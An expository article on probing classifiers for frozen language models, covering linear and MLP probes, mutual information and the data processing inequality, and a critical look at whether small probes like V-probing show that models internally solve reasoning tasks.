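# What a small probe can add to a frozen model's representation

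## Probes, and three ways one can succeed

A probe is a small classifier trained to predict a property of an input from a neural network's internal activations, while the network's weights stay fixed. Probes are among the most widely used tools for analysing what neural networks represent, according to the survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026). In a language model, the property might be a word's part of speech, a sentence's sentiment or, in more recent work, the answer to a logic puzzle.

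When a probe predicts a property well, people often run together four conclusions: that the network's activations contain information about the property, that this information is easy to read off, that the network computed it, and that the network uses it to produce its output. A good score does not support all four equally. On hard problems, the claim that the network did the computing usually rests on the assumption that the probe is too small to have done it. Whether that assumption is right depends on what a probe is and how it can get answers right.

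### How a probe is made

A language model splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and gives each token a vector, which is a list of numbers. The model's layers then update these vectors in sequence. The representation is the vector at one chosen layer and position, and an ordinary probe receives only that vector.

Suppose the property is whether a number named in the text is even. A researcher collects inputs that each name a number and labels the number even or odd. She runs every input through the frozen model, whose weights do not change, and records the representation vector at the number's token. She then trains a classifier on some of these labeled vectors and tests it on the rest.

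Levy and Geva (2024) follow this recipe to probe for digits in *Language Models Encode Numbers Using Digit Representations in Base 10*. They feed a model the numbers up to 2,000 as bare strings and record the vector at the last token in every layer. Fu, Zhou and colleagues (2026) probe for evenness in *Convergent Evolution*, starting with the token embeddings, the vectors that represent tokens before any layer has acted on them.

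*Probing Classifiers*, Belinkov's critical review of the method, describes the set-up with two functions. The model $f$ maps an input $x$ to its output, and $f_l(x)$ is the representation of $x$ at layer $l$. The probe $g$ maps $f_l(x)$ to the property $z$. Training the probe changes $g$ but not $f$. The probe's answers can therefore reflect both what $f_l(x)$ contains and what $g$ learned from the labels.

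Alain and Bengio (2016) introduced the name "linear classifier probes" in *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes*. They attached probes to the layers of image-recognition networks and compared them to thermometers placed at many points. Belinkov traces similar experiments on word vectors back to 2015.

### Linear probes and MLP probes

Take a representation of 768 numbers, a common width for smaller language models. A linear probe for evenness multiplies each of the 768 activations by a weight, adds up the products, adds one constant (the bias), and outputs "even" if the total is positive. Geometrically, it places a flat boundary in the 768-dimensional space, with everything on one side counted as even. *Implicit Representations of Grammaticality in Language Models* (2026) uses a probe of this form to separate grammatical from ungrammatical sentences:

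$$p = \sigma(w \cdot h + b)$$

Here $h$ is the representation, $w$ the weights and $b$ the bias, and $\sigma$ converts the total into a probability between 0 and 1. With 768 weights and one bias, the probe has 769 parameters. Alain and Bengio give their probe one output per class, which for two classes doubles the count to 1,538. The extra parameters add no new boundaries, because only the difference between the two outputs decides the answer.

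Training a probe lowers its cross-entropy, a penalty that grows as the probability it assigns to the correct label shrinks. For a linear probe this is a convex problem, as Alain and Bengio point out, so training cannot get stuck in a poor local solution. A low score from a well-trained linear probe therefore probably reflects the representation, the form of the probe and the examples rather than bad luck in training.

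A multilayer perceptron (MLP) probe puts one or more hidden layers between the representation and the answer. Each hidden unit computes its own weighted sum of the activations and then applies a nonlinear function, commonly one that replaces negative sums with zero. The output layer takes a weighted sum of the results. Because of the nonlinear function, the boundary between even and odd can curve or break into separate pieces.

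A hidden layer can add many parameters to a probe. *Type and Complexity Signals in Multilingual Question Representations* (2025) probes 768-dimensional sentence vectors with a hidden layer of 384 units. With biases and a single output, such a probe has 768 × 384 + 384 parameters in the hidden layer and 384 + 1 in the output layer. The total is 295,681, over 380 times as many as in the linear probe. With only ten hidden units, the total would be 7,701. People call probes across this whole range "small", usually in comparison with the frozen model's millions or billions of parameters.

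Researchers disagree about whether to prefer simple or complex probes, and much of the disagreement is about what "information" means. *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* (Hewitt and Liang, 2019) presents arguments for both. A simple probe finds only easily accessible information, which may be what the researcher wants, but it could miss a useful property that no flat boundary can separate in the activations. In his review, Belinkov warns that complex probes may infer features the network never uses, but he also reports the argument that only the most complex probe gives the best estimate of how much information the representation holds.

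### Bits, entropy and mutual information

Information theory measures uncertainty in bits. One bit is the uncertainty about a fair coin before it lands. For a variable $Z$ whose outcomes have probabilities $p_1, p_2, \ldots$, the entropy is

$$H(Z) = -\sum_i p_i \log_2 p_i$$

A fair coin flip has an entropy of 1 bit. A coin that lands heads nine times in ten has an entropy of about 0.47 bits, because always guessing heads will usually be right. Half the numbers from 0 to 999 are even, so the label "even or odd" has an entropy of 1 bit. One in ten is divisible by ten, so the label "divisible by ten or not" has an entropy of about 0.47 bits.

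The mutual information between two variables is the number of bits by which knowing one of them reduces the uncertainty about the other. With $R$ for the representation,

$$I(Z;R) = H(Z) - H(Z \mid R)$$

where the last term is the entropy of the label that remains once $R$ is known. Someone who sees only the last digit of a number has no uncertainty left about whether it is even, so the last digit has 1 bit of mutual information with the label. The hundreds digit has none, because fifty of the numbers from 300 to 399 are even and fifty are odd. A report of evenness that is wrong one time in ten, whichever the true answer, leaves 0.47 bits of uncertainty and so is worth 0.53.

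A yes-or-no property contains at most one bit of information. In Alain and Bengio's example of a savannah photograph, the answer to "Lion or no lion?" is at most one bit, however many bits the pixels take up.

The definition assumes a reader with unlimited computing power, which real probes lack. It ignores how hard the information is to extract, so a number written in Roman numerals, or in a cipher with a different symbol for every number, has the same 1 bit about whether it is even as the number written in ordinary digits.

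A representation might hold only a number's size, as a position on a line from 0 to 999. The position determines whether the number is even, so the mutual information between the representation and evenness is 1 bit. A linear probe, however, can cut the line only once, and even and odd numbers alternate all along it. Fu and colleagues prove a bound for this kind of layout, which implies that no single cut can classify more than 501 of the 1,000 numbers correctly. A probe can reach 501, for example, by calling 0 even and everything else odd. Belinkov notes that training a probe can be seen as estimating mutual information, and in this case a linear probe's estimate would be far below the true value of 1 bit.

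### Training accuracy and held-out accuracy

Training accuracy is the share of correct answers on the examples used to fit the probe, and held-out accuracy is the share on examples not used to fit it. Only held-out accuracy can show that the probe has learned something that applies to new examples.

A probe's accuracy needs a baseline for comparison. Guessing whether a number is even gets 50%, and a probe that always answers "no" to "divisible by ten" gets 90% without using the representation. A property counts as decodable when a given kind of probe predicts it above a stated baseline on items it was not trained on. Fu and colleagues use Cohen's kappa, which accounts for the baseline and is 0 for guessing and 1 for perfect predictions. With two equally common classes, an accuracy of 90% is a kappa of 0.8.

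Fu and colleagues have only 1,000 examples for their test of evenness, because the tokenizer they use gives each number from 0 to 999 its own token. To make full use of them, they use ten-fold cross-validation. They divide the examples into ten groups of 100, train on nine groups, test on the tenth, and repeat until every group has been the test set. They do this with three random seeds and average the 30 runs.

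Many studies keep a third portion of the data, the validation set, for choosing among probes. A researcher who tries a dozen layers and several kinds of probe, then reports whichever did best on the test set, has in effect fitted the choice of layer and probe to the test set. *Frozen but Not Always Accessible* (2026), which studies models of DNA sequences, avoids this by setting aside a tenth of the training data to pick the configuration and using the test set only for the final report. Where it shows the best test score across all configurations, it labels that score a diagnostic.

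A probe can also label new sentences correctly by storing the label for each number it saw in training. If the training data include "48 eggs" and the test data include "48 steps", a probe that stored the label for 48 would get the test example right. To test whether a probe has learned anything general about evenness, the training data must exclude every number used in the test. Levy and Geva do this when probing for digits, training on 1,800 numbers and testing on the other 200.

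### Reading, memorising and working out

Say a probe labels numbers even or odd with high accuracy. It could be doing so in three quite different ways.

A probe may succeed by reading an answer that is already explicit in the activations. In this case, even numbers score high and odd numbers score low along some direction in the 768-dimensional space. Training only has to find that direction and a threshold, and the probe works for unseen numbers because they also fall on the correct side.

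The probe may memorise the labels. In that case, the representation identifies the number, and the probe's parameters store the label that went with it. *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) describes a lookup "probe" without learned parameters, which returns the label a word had in the training set or, for a word not in that set, the most common label. Applied to numbers, the lookup table would score 100% on the training numbers and about 50% on the rest. It would score just as well on the training numbers if the researcher had labelled them by tossing coins. Control tasks exploit this by using random but fixed labels. Alain and Bengio warned that a probe with too many features to fit could overfit in this way, which would make its measurements meaningless.

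A probe can also succeed by computing whether a number is even from other facts in the activations. Levy and Geva argue that language models represent a number digit by digit, with the possible values of each digit arranged in order around a circle. Suppose a representation encodes the last digit this way and has no separate feature for evenness. Even and odd digits alternate around the circle, so a linear probe, which divides the circle with one straight line, can classify at most six of the ten digits correctly.

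An MLP probe with five hidden units can classify all ten digits correctly. Each unit uses a linear boundary to separate one even digit on the circle from the other nine, so its output is positive at that digit and zero at the others. The output layer adds the five outputs and predicts "even" when the sum is above zero. The probe thus constructs an evenness feature that the representation did not contain. At a width of 768, the whole probe has 3,851 parameters. It labels 48 correctly even if 48 never appeared in training, provided that other numbers ending in 8 did.

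The probe can do this only if the representation gives it suitable inputs. If the representation gave only a number's size, a probe with one hidden layer would need close to a thousand units to follow the alternation between odd and even numbers, and it could learn where each bend should go only from the labels. It would again be memorising, so if the researcher trained it on 47 and 49 but held back 48, it would most likely call 48 odd as well.

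The distinction between reading an answer from a representation and computing it is not sharp. If ten separate activations each marked one possible last digit, a linear probe could detect evenness by adding up the five for even digits. One could say that the model had nearly represented evenness already, or that the probe computed it from the digit in one easy step. For evenness, the choice of description hardly matters.

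Testing a probe on numbers it has not seen shows whether it has memorised its training examples. It does not show whether the probe reads the answer from the representation or works it out, since both abilities carry over to new cases. Hewitt and Liang ask whether the representation encodes the structure or the probe has just learned the task, and they observe that a sufficiently expressive probe with enough data can learn any task from any lossless encoding of the input. Potts likewise says in the lecture slides *Analysis methods in NLP* that training a probe is hard to distinguish from ordinary supervised learning with an unusual choice of input features, and that at least some of what the researcher finds is likely to be stored in the probe.

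### Why working out matters most for hard tasks

For evenness, the most the probe could contribute is dividing a circle into five slices, and learning whether the probe or the model made the division would hardly change anyone's view of a language model. The question matters more for hard tasks. *Reasoning as State Transition* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) probes language models on logic puzzles and mathematics problems, applying a nearly linear probe before the model has written any of its answer. It treats the probe's accuracy as a measure of whether the model internally encodes the solution. In the true-or-false versions of the tasks, random guessing would be right half the time.

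Memorising is the lesser worry here, because a researcher can test the probe on fresh puzzles. The clues of a well-posed puzzle determine its solution, so to the extent that a representation preserves the clues, it has mutual information with the answer, even if nothing has solved the puzzle yet. If the probe reads an answer already in the representation, the model solved the puzzle in one pass, before writing a word, but if the probe works the answer out from the clues, the model may only have encoded the clues. Held-out accuracy could be identical in both cases, so researchers who think the model solved the puzzle appeal to the size of the probe.

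## The argument that the probe is too small to have solved the task

The appeal to size often takes up no more than a sentence or two of a paper. Written out in full, it runs:

1. The part of the system that the researcher trains is small.
2. Nothing so small could produce the answers from inputs that do not already hold them worked out.
3. A network without learned weights gives the probe no such help.
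4. The probe succeeds on items outside its training data.
5. So the model's frozen weights do the work.

Researchers often also conclude that the model itself computes the answer when it runs normally and uses it when generating text. This stronger conclusion needs separate evidence, because none of the argument's premises are about the text the model generates.

The argument works by elimination. A correct answer to a new puzzle could come from the parameters the researcher trained, the untrained architecture's processing of the text, or the weights the model learned before probing. The probe's small size is meant to rule out the trained parameters, and the comparison with an untrained network is meant to rule out the architecture. Success on new puzzles rules out memorised labels. That leaves the learned weights, provided that the trained parameters and the architecture cannot solve the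 puzzle together.

The argument depends mostly on premise 2, which cannot hold for every task. An MLP probe with 3,851 parameters can compute whether a number is even from the position of its last digit on a circle. The premise therefore holds only for tasks that are too hard for a probe of a given size. People tend to judge a task's difficulty by how hard they would find it themselves, which may be a poor guide to what a probe with a few hundred thousand parameters can do.

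### How V-probing works

In Part 2.1 of *Physics of Language Models*, Ye, Xu and colleagues (2024) make this argument about a small language model that solves school mathematics problems. They trained the model from scratch on problems generated by a program, so they know exactly what its training data contained. It uses the architecture of GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, with a newer way of encoding word positions. It has 12 layers and vectors of 768 numbers.

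The trained model solves about 99% of new problems of the lengths seen in training, and its solutions almost never include an unnecessary step. Ye and colleagues wanted to know how it does this, since avoiding unnecessary steps seems to require identifying in advance which quantities are needed.

An ordinary linear probe is awkward for this question. It takes in one vector and always answers the same question about it, whereas "Is this quantity necessary?" makes sense only once someone has named the quantity. The problems allow around 100,000 possible names. V-probing, short for "variable probing", puts the name into the model's input:

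1. Cut the text at the point of interest, for example after the question and before the first word of the solution.
2. Append the name of the quantity, with one special token to open it and another to close it. If the query concerns two quantities, append both names with a further token between them.
3. Run the whole text through the frozen model and take the last layer's vector at the closing token.
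4. Feed this vector to a linear probe, which gives the answer.
5. Train the linear probe together with a "rank-8" change to the model's input embeddings, and leave all the other weights as they are.

A rank-8 change adds a mixture of eight shared vectors to every token's embedding. Training sets the eight vectors and how much of each to add for each token. With GPT-2's standard vocabulary of 50,257 tokens, that makes 8 × (50,257 + 768), or 408,200 trainable numbers, although the ones for tokens that never occur in the problems have no effect. This is about 0.4% of the model's roughly 100 million parameters, but more than 500 times the 769 parameters in the linear probe for evenness.

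Ye and colleagues call the method "nearly linear" and describe the change to the embeddings as arguably the minimum that the task requires. The model's training data contained no special tokens of this kind and no problems that ended with only the name of a quantity, so something has to adapt the input to the new format.

The drawback of this adaptation is that it changes what the frozen layers compute as well as what the linear probe reads, because the embeddings come before those layers. The change also applies to every token in the text, including those of the problem itself.

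The appended name also passes through all 12 layers, and at each layer the model can use the whole problem. A correct answer therefore shows that the adapted network can supply the answer when queried, but the answer may not have been there before the query. Ye and colleagues nevertheless conclude that the model knows the full list of necessary quantities before it starts its solution.

### Six properties of one problem

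One of the easier problems from the paper concerns two schools, Central High and Riverview High, with studios that contain bags. All arithmetic is modulo 23, which means that counting starts again from 0 after 22, so 30 becomes 7. Put into plainer English, the problem gives these facts, which the program shuffles before the model sees them:

- Each dance studio has 17 school daypacks.
- Each film studio has 13 messenger backpacks.
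- The number of film studios at Central High is the number of daypacks in each dance studio plus the number of messenger backpacks in each film studio.
- The number of daypacks in each film studio is 12 more than the sum of its messenger backpacks and the number of film studios at Central High.
- The number of film studios at Riverview High is 5 times the sum of all backpacks in each film studio and the daypacks in each dance studio.
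- The number of dance studios at Riverview High is the sum of four quantities, one of which is the total number of backpacks at Central High.

The question is how many backpacks Central High has, with all arithmetic done modulo 23. The school has 17 + 13 = 30 film studios, which becomes 7. Each studio has 12 + 13 + 7 = 32 daypacks, which becomes 9, and 13 messenger backpacks, for a total of 22 backpacks per studio. The school therefore has 7 × 22 = 154 backpacks, which becomes 16. The model also has to learn that daypacks and messenger backpacks both count as backpacks, because this isn't stated in the problem.

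Ye and colleagues probe for six properties of such problems:

- **Necessary**, written nece(A): the answer to the question requires quantity A.
- **Depends on**, dep(A, B): A depends on B, either directly or through other quantities.
- **Known**, known(A): the solution so far has already computed A.
- **Value**, value(A): the number that the solution gave for A, from 0 to 22, or the code 23 if it has not computed A yet.
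- **Can come next**, can_next(A): the solution has computed everything that A depends on, so the next sentence could compute A.
- **Necessary and next**, nece_next(A): A can come next and is also necessary.

The number of daypacks in each dance studio is necessary to answer the question, because the number of film studios at Central High depends on it. It looks irrelevant because the problem puts no dance studios at Central High. The number of film studios at Riverview High is unnecessary, because no step in computing the answer uses it.

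The "depends on" relation also covers quantities that aren't necessary for the answer. For example, the number of dance studios at Riverview High depends on the number of daypacks in each dance studio, through Central High's total, but not vice versa. Just before the last line of the solution, the number of film studios at Riverview High could be computed next, but only Central High's total is both ready to compute and necessary.

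These properties vary a good deal in difficulty. "Known" and "value" require only a search through the solution written so far. "Depends on" requires tracing which sentences mention which quantities, possibly through a long chain, but no arithmetic. Once the model has the question, "necessary" is the same task, because a quantity is necessary if the quantity in the question depends on it.

Ye and colleagues show that solving the full problems was hard for larger models of the time. Even with five worked examples, GPT-4o was close to guessing on problems of 11 or more operations. This does not show how hard the probed properties are, because a system could trace every dependence correctly and still never get a final answer right.

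### Accuracy on the mathematics problems

The probe answers most of these queries correctly. On medium problems, where training stopped at 15 arithmetic operations, it classifies 99.8% of quantities correctly as necessary or unnecessary when the solution takes 15 operations and 94.7% when it takes 23. On hard problems, where training stopped at 21 operations, the figures are 99.6% at 21 and 95.5% at 32. For "can come next", accuracy is still 98.9% at 32 operations. (These figures are for problems that put the question last, as are those below.)

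For two of the properties, most labels are "no", so always answering "no" would be right for 83% of "depends on" queries and 92% of "necessary and next" queries. Ye and colleagues therefore also report accuracy separately for each label. At 32 operations, the probe is right on 99.2% of the "depends on" pairs labeled "yes" and 98.7% of those labeled "no". For "necessary and next", the figures are 90.4% and 98.9%.

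To support premise 3, they ran the same probe on a randomly initialised transformer. They describe the trained model's accuracies as high for all six properties, except on the very hardest problems, compared with both this baseline and always giving the most common answer. They conclude from a large gap that the signals must have come from the pretrained weights, or "be very close to having" come from them. The qualification is sensible, because a gap between the two networks shows that the learned weights made a difference but not that they account for all of the accuracy.

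The evidence that the probe works on new problems is unusually good. Ye and colleagues sorted the problems by solution template, the pattern of steps left when the names and numbers are removed. They excluded some templates from the training of both the model and the probes, and used them only for testing. Many test problems are also longer than any in training. Memorised solutions therefore could not account for these results.

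### A small probe with a great deal of training

The trainable part of this probe is small, but it was trained on a lot of data. On the medium problems, the probe was trained for 100,000 steps with a batch size of 256 sequences. The model was pretrained for the same number of steps with a batch size of 512, so the probe was trained on half as many tokens as the model. On the hard problems, the probe had half the steps and half the batch size, so it was trained on a quarter as many.

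This matters for premise 2 because the number of trainable parameters limits what the probe can store, while the amount of training affects how well those parameters are set. When some of the parameters sit in front of a 12-layer network, long training might find ways of using the network that short training would miss. Ye and colleagues call the probe "lightweight", which is fair only as a description of its parameter count.

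In Part 2.2 of *Physics of Language Models*, which is mainly about teaching models to correct their own mistakes, Ye, Xu and colleagues (2024) trained two versions of a probe to detect when the model had started to compute a quantity too early. This is the "can come next" property again. The first version was the original rank-8 probe. The second had more trainable parameters but used only 0.25% of the data, to test whether a small number of examples would be enough. Both were about 99% accurate.

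The result makes it less likely that the original probe needed its huge training set, at least for this property. But the second version used extra parameters to reduce the data it needed. The argument would be stronger with a probe that had as few parameters as the first and as little training data as the second.

### Logic puzzles in a general-purpose model

Zhang and colleagues trained a probe on much less data. They applied V-probing to Qwen2.5-7B, a general-purpose model with about seven billion parameters, using a rank-4 change to the embeddings. Because this model has a larger vocabulary and wider vectors, the change still has roughly 620,000 trainable numbers, though this is less than a hundredth of one percent of the model. For the puzzles, they trained on 20,000 items and went through them ten times, whereas Ye and colleagues' probe for medium problems was trained on 25.6 million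 sequences.

They chose four tasks, each in a true-or-false version and a multiple-choice version:

- **Zebra puzzles** list clues about a row of houses, such as "Bob is directly left of Carol", and ask who lives in a given house. The hard ones have four or five houses and as many attributes for each resident.
- **Syllogisms**, from a dataset called MuseD, require a chain of 3 to 25 deductions. From "All W are Rho", "All Rho are S", "All S are Q" and "All Q are not N", for example, it follows that no W is N. The easy version gives the premises in order, the medium version shuffles them, and the hard version shuffles them and adds irrelevant ones.
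- **MATH** is a collection of competition mathematics problems. The probe judges one candidate answer or picks between two.
- **HaluEval** asks factual questions, such as the year of an album's release, and needs very little reasoning. Zhang and colleagues included it for comparison.

A small probe could also have scored well on the original HaluEval data by judging length instead of correctness, because the correct answers were mostly short and the false ones were full sentences. Zhang and colleagues had GPT-4o rewrite the false answers in the same short style before they trained any probes. A puzzle generator may leave less obvious cues that nobody notices.

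The table gives the percentage of correct answers before the model has written anything. The first column of figures is the score from always giving the most common answer.

| Task | Most common answer | Untrained network | Pretrained model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zebra, true/false, hard | 50.00 | 52.20 | 60.25 |
| Zebra, true/false, medium | 50.00 | 53.80 | 63.65 |
| Zebra, true/false, easy | 50.00 | 51.20 | 80.65 |
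| Zebra, multiple choice, hard | 22.22 | 25.00 | 37.00 |
| Zebra, multiple choice, medium | 28.57 | 30.95 | 49.55 |
| Zebra, multiple choice, easy | 40.00 | 43.25 | 78.90 |
| Syllogisms, true/false, hard | 50.00 | 51.72 | 92.44 |
| Syllogisms, true/false, medium | 50.00 | 51.36 | 100.00 |
| Syllogisms, true/false, easy | 50.00 | 52.68 | 100.00 |
| Syllogisms, multiple choice, hard | 25.00 | 35.28 | 89.08 |
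| Syllogisms, multiple choice, medium | 25.00 | 55.00 | 100.00 |
| Syllogisms, multiple choice, easy | 25.00 | 57.24 | 100.00 |
| MATH, true/false | 50.00 | 53.70 | 64.90 |
| MATH, two candidates | 50.00 | 51.45 | 60.95 |
| HaluEval, true/false | 50.00 | 52.31 | 60.02 |
| HaluEval, two candidates | 50.00 | 51.13 | 60.81 |

The pretrained model beats the untrained network on every task, but the margins vary widely. On hard true-or-false syllogisms, the pretrained model scores 92.44% and the untrained network 51.72%, a 40-point gap that is hard to explain without the learned weights. On hard true-or-false zebra puzzles, the scores are 60.25% and 52.20%. A system that solved one puzzle in five and guessed on the rest would score about 60%. The frozen weights therefore solve few hard zebra puzzles, if any, and a weak statistical pattern in the clues would produce the same score.

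Zhang and colleagues defend premise 2 by deriving an upper bound on how well a probe of limited capacity can fit random labels, and by applying V-probing to a randomly initialised model. They report that the latter "fails to outperform majority guessing", which they say confirms that the tasks are complex enough and that the pretrained model's accuracy comes mainly from its existing parameters.

Their own figures for multiple-choice syllogisms do not fit that description. Always giving the most common answer to these four-way questions would score 25%, but the small trained probe on the untrained network scored 57.24% on the easy problems, 55.00% on the medium ones and 35.28% on the hard ones. Whatever the reason, premise 3 is false as stated for these tasks.

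On the other tasks, the untrained network scores within four points of what always giving the most common answer would score. But it beats that baseline on all sixteen tasks, which would be surprising if the true difference were zero. With 2,000 test items, the standard error of a score near 50% is about 1.1 points, so its 53.80% on the medium zebra puzzles is probably more than luck.

A weaker form of the argument can still hold. On the medium multiple-choice syllogisms, the pretrained model scores 45 points higher than the untrained network, and its learned weights presumably account for most of that gap. But the untrained network's score shows that the problems contain something a small probe can exploit even when the network beneath it has learned nothing. Some of the perfect scores may rest on the same thing, and we can't tell how much by subtracting one accuracy from the other.

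A test item can also be new to the probe but not to the model. Ye and colleagues controlled what both had seen. Zhang and colleagues tested their probes on MATH problems held out from probe training, but the collection has been public since 2021, and Qwen2.5's pretraining data may include some of the problems and their solutions. In that case the frozen weights would still supply the answer, but by recall rather than by solving the problem.

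### From the weights to what the model writes

Both groups go beyond claiming that the frozen weights solve the task. On their conference slides for *Physics of Language Models*, Ye and colleagues write that the model "mentally computes all-pair dependency graph before the question is asked". Zhang and colleagues see signs of a strong latent ability to reason, partly because probing the model before it wrote anything was more accurate than its written answers on 10 of the 16 tasks.

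Comparing the probe with the model's written answers favours the probe, which was trained on thousands of labelled examples of the exact question in the exact format. The model had no such training. Some of the probe's advantage could therefore come from learning the task, and a model that writes poor answers may be failing at the format as well as the reasoning.

Ye and colleagues have better evidence, because they compared the probe's errors with the model's. They changed which quantity finished problems asked for, so that the model would compute unnecessary quantities more often. In the longest of these problems, the model's correct solutions computed 1,566 unnecessary quantities. The probe, which ran before the model began its solution, correctly labelled only 370 of them (23.6%) as unnecessary, although its accuracy over all quantities in such problems was 92.0%. So when the model computed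 an unnecessary quantity, the probe had usually labelled it necessary beforehand.

Wrong solutions show a weaker version of the same pattern. The first mistake was usually trying to compute a quantity that was not ready. At 32 operations, the probe for "can come next" recognised 62.5% of these cases, compared with its usual accuracy of 98.9%.

They also probed each layer of a 20-layer model. The early layers did well at identifying necessary quantities only a step or two from the one in the question, and later layers were better at more distant ones. One would expect this if the network follows the chain of dependence a little further at each layer.

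Together, these results make it plausible that the small model works out which quantities are necessary and acts on that information. But the results are correlations, and some quantities may be hard to classify. The probe and the model could then make mistakes on the same ones even if the model doesn't use the information the probe reads.

Zhang and colleagues ran a similar check on Qwen and found almost no connection. For each problem, they took the probability the probe gave to the correct answer before the model wrote anything, and tested whether it was higher on problems the model went on to answer correctly. Their measure is the chance that this probability is higher for a problem the model got right than for one it got wrong, so 0.5 means no relation. For the instruction-tuned version, it was 0.57 on hard true-or-false syllogisms, 0.55 on hard true-or-false zebra puzzles and 0.59 on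 true-or-false MATH. When they probed again after the model had written its reasoning, the figures rose to 0.85, 0.86 and 0.70.

Further training also affects written accuracy and probe accuracy differently. Zhang and colleagues compared the base model with six descendants that had been trained further in various ways, including on worked reasoning. On hard true-or-false zebra puzzles, the largest gain was 30.05 points in written accuracy and 2.05 points in probe accuracy. They conclude that the model's final answer is largely independent of its initial representation. So even if the frozen weights gave the probe its answers, Qwen seems to have reached most of its written answers on these tasks in some other way.

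## What information theory says a probe cannot add

In the argument from size, either the model or the probe must have contributed the solution to a puzzle. The data processing inequality, a theorem of information theory, implies that a fixed probe of any size adds no information to the representation it reads. This favours crediting the model, but the theorem also implies that the model adds no information to the text it reads.

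### The data processing inequality

Let $Z$ be the label, $X$ the input text, $R$ the representation and $\hat{Z}$ the probe's prediction. They form a chain:

$$Z \to X \to R \to \hat{Z}$$

The arrows mean that each variable depends on the earlier ones only through its immediate neighbour. The frozen model computes $R$ from $X$ without seeing $Z$, and the trained probe computes $\hat{Z}$ from $R$ without seeing $X$ or $Z$. For any such chain,

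$$I(Z;X) \;\ge\; I(Z;R) \;\ge\; I(Z;\hat{Z})$$

The proof uses the chain rule, which lets one add up the information in two variables one at a time, in either order. For $X$ and $R$ it gives:

$$I(Z;X) + I(Z;R \mid X) \;=\; I(Z;X,R) \;=\; I(Z;R) + I(Z;X \mid R)$$

The term $I(Z;R \mid X)$ is the information that $R$ gives about the label to someone who already has $X$. It is zero because that person can compute $R$ by running the model. The term $I(Z;X \mid R)$ cannot be negative, because extra knowledge never increases uncertainty on average. So $I(Z;X)$ is at least as large as $I(Z;R)$. The same steps, with $R$ and $\hat{Z}$ in place of $X$ and $R$, show that $I(Z;R)$ is at least as large as $I(Z;\hat{Z})$.

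Suppose a representation keeps only the hundreds digit of a number from 0 to 999. It then contains 0 bits of information about whether the number is even, so no probe, however large, can beat guessing on new numbers. If a probe does beat guessing on new items by more than luck would explain, the representation must have contained some information about the label.

The proof assumes that the probe's weights are constants, which holds when a researcher tests the probe on new items. On its training items, however, the weights already contain information about the labels, so the prediction depends on the label through the weights as well as through $R$.

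V-probing trains a change to the embeddings, and the altered network then computes a new representation, $R'$, from the text. Because $R'$ is not a function of $R$, the data processing inequality limits it to the information in the text, not to the information in $R$. The altered network might therefore preserve a fact that the original network has lost by its last layer.

### The model adds no information either

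The text of a well-posed puzzle determines the answer, so it already contains all the information about the answer. The frozen model can preserve that information or lose some of it, but neither the model nor the probe can add to it, as measured in bits.

The same reasoning applies between layers. Each layer uses only the output of the layer before, so the mutual information between the representation and a label cannot increase with depth. Yet linear probes often do better on a middle layer than on an early one. In *Understanding Probe Behaviors Through Variational Bounds of Mutual Information*, Choi, Jung and Watanabe (2023) probed a speech model with 24 layers and 300 million parameters for which of 76 words a short clip contained. The linear probe's estimate of the mutual information peaked in the middle layers.

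They then trained all the layers above the chosen one along with the final linear layer, in effect using the rest of the network as a much larger probe. This always gave higher estimates than the linear probe. Choi and colleagues conclude that information becomes easier for a linear probe to pick up in the middle layers, even while the true amount stays the same or falls.

### When the representation determines the sentence

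*Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* takes this reasoning to its conclusion. Suppose that every sentence gives a different sequence of vectors, so that someone with unlimited computing power could recover the sentence from the vectors. The sentence is then a function of the representation as well as the other way round. The data processing inequality applies in both directions, which gives

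$$I(Z;X) = I(Z;R)$$

for every property $Z$. The representation has exactly as much information about grammar, or about the answer to a puzzle, as the text itself.

The paper therefore calls Hewitt and Liang's question, whether the representation encodes the structure or the probe has just learned the task, a false dichotomy. In terms of mutual information there is no difference between the two. Its advice is to use the most accurate probe available, however large. The reason is that any probe $q$ gives a lower bound,

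$$I(Z;R) \;\ge\; H(Z) - H_q(Z \mid R)$$

where $H_q(Z \mid R)$ is the probe's expected cross-entropy on new items, in bits. A more accurate probe brings the bound closer to the true value.

The advice is sound for anyone who wants to measure mutual information. But the paper also acknowledges that a perfect probe would tell us only about language, not about the representation, because its assumption implies, before any probe is trained, that the representation has the same information as the sentence.

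The paper's experiments measured how much more information probes could extract from a word's representation in its sentence than from the word alone, using the language model multilingual BERT. The main control was fastText, which gives a word the same vector in every sentence. In English, the label for a word's grammatical relation, such as subject or object, had an entropy of 4.48 bits. A probe on fastText left 1.00 bit of uncertainty, and a probe on BERT left 0.45. The gain of 0.55 bits, about 12% of the entropy, was the largest over fastText in any of the eleven languages. For parts of speech, BERT beat fastText in only five languages, each time by less than 9%.

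These figures date from 2020 and cover two tasks in which the word alone provides most of the information about the answer, so they are a poor guide to how much information a current model's representations contain about a logic puzzle.

Some of the estimates also contradict the theory. For parts of speech in Turkish, the estimate for BERT was 0.13 bits lower than for fastText. It should be at least as high, because the theory assumes that every BERT vector is unique, so each one determines the word and therefore its fastText vector. The paper attributes such results to the difficulty of learning that mapping from limited data.

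A second control gave each word its own vector, initially random and then trained with the probe. Like a fastText vector, it identifies the word, so the two should carry the same information about the word's part of speech. But in Tamil, where part of speech had an entropy of 3.15 bits, the probe on fastText left 0.47 bits unexplained and the probe on the second control left 1.57. The training set had only 6,329 words, and fastText vectors place similar words close together, which helps a probe with words it has not seen. The probes therefore differed by 1.1 bits in what they could extract, even though the mutual information was the same. The paper ends by urging researchers to find a rigorous measure of how easy information is to extract.

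### Whether language models preserve the whole prompt

In 2020, the assumption that different sentences always give different vectors rested on a brief argument: there are countably many sentences but uncountably many vectors, so two sentences are very unlikely to share one. *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible* (Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues, 2025) gives a proof for models that read text from left to right, as most chatbots do. It shows that, with probability one, the function from a prompt to the vector at its last token is injective, meaning that different prompts always give different vectors.

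The proof makes several assumptions about the model and its training:

- The vocabulary and the maximum prompt length are finite.
- Every component of the network is real-analytic, a strong form of smoothness that common activation functions such as GELU have.
- The initial weights come from a continuous random distribution, such as a Gaussian.
- Training takes a finite number of gradient descent steps, with step sizes between 0 and 1.

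The squared distance between the vectors of two different prompts is a real-analytic function of the model's weights. Such a function is either zero everywhere or zero only on a set of zero volume, where randomly chosen weights have no chance of landing. Nikolaou and colleagues rule out the first case by constructing weights for which the distance is not zero, so randomly chosen weights give the two prompts different vectors. The vectors also remain different after training, because a gradient descent step cannot map a region with positive volume into a set of zero volume.

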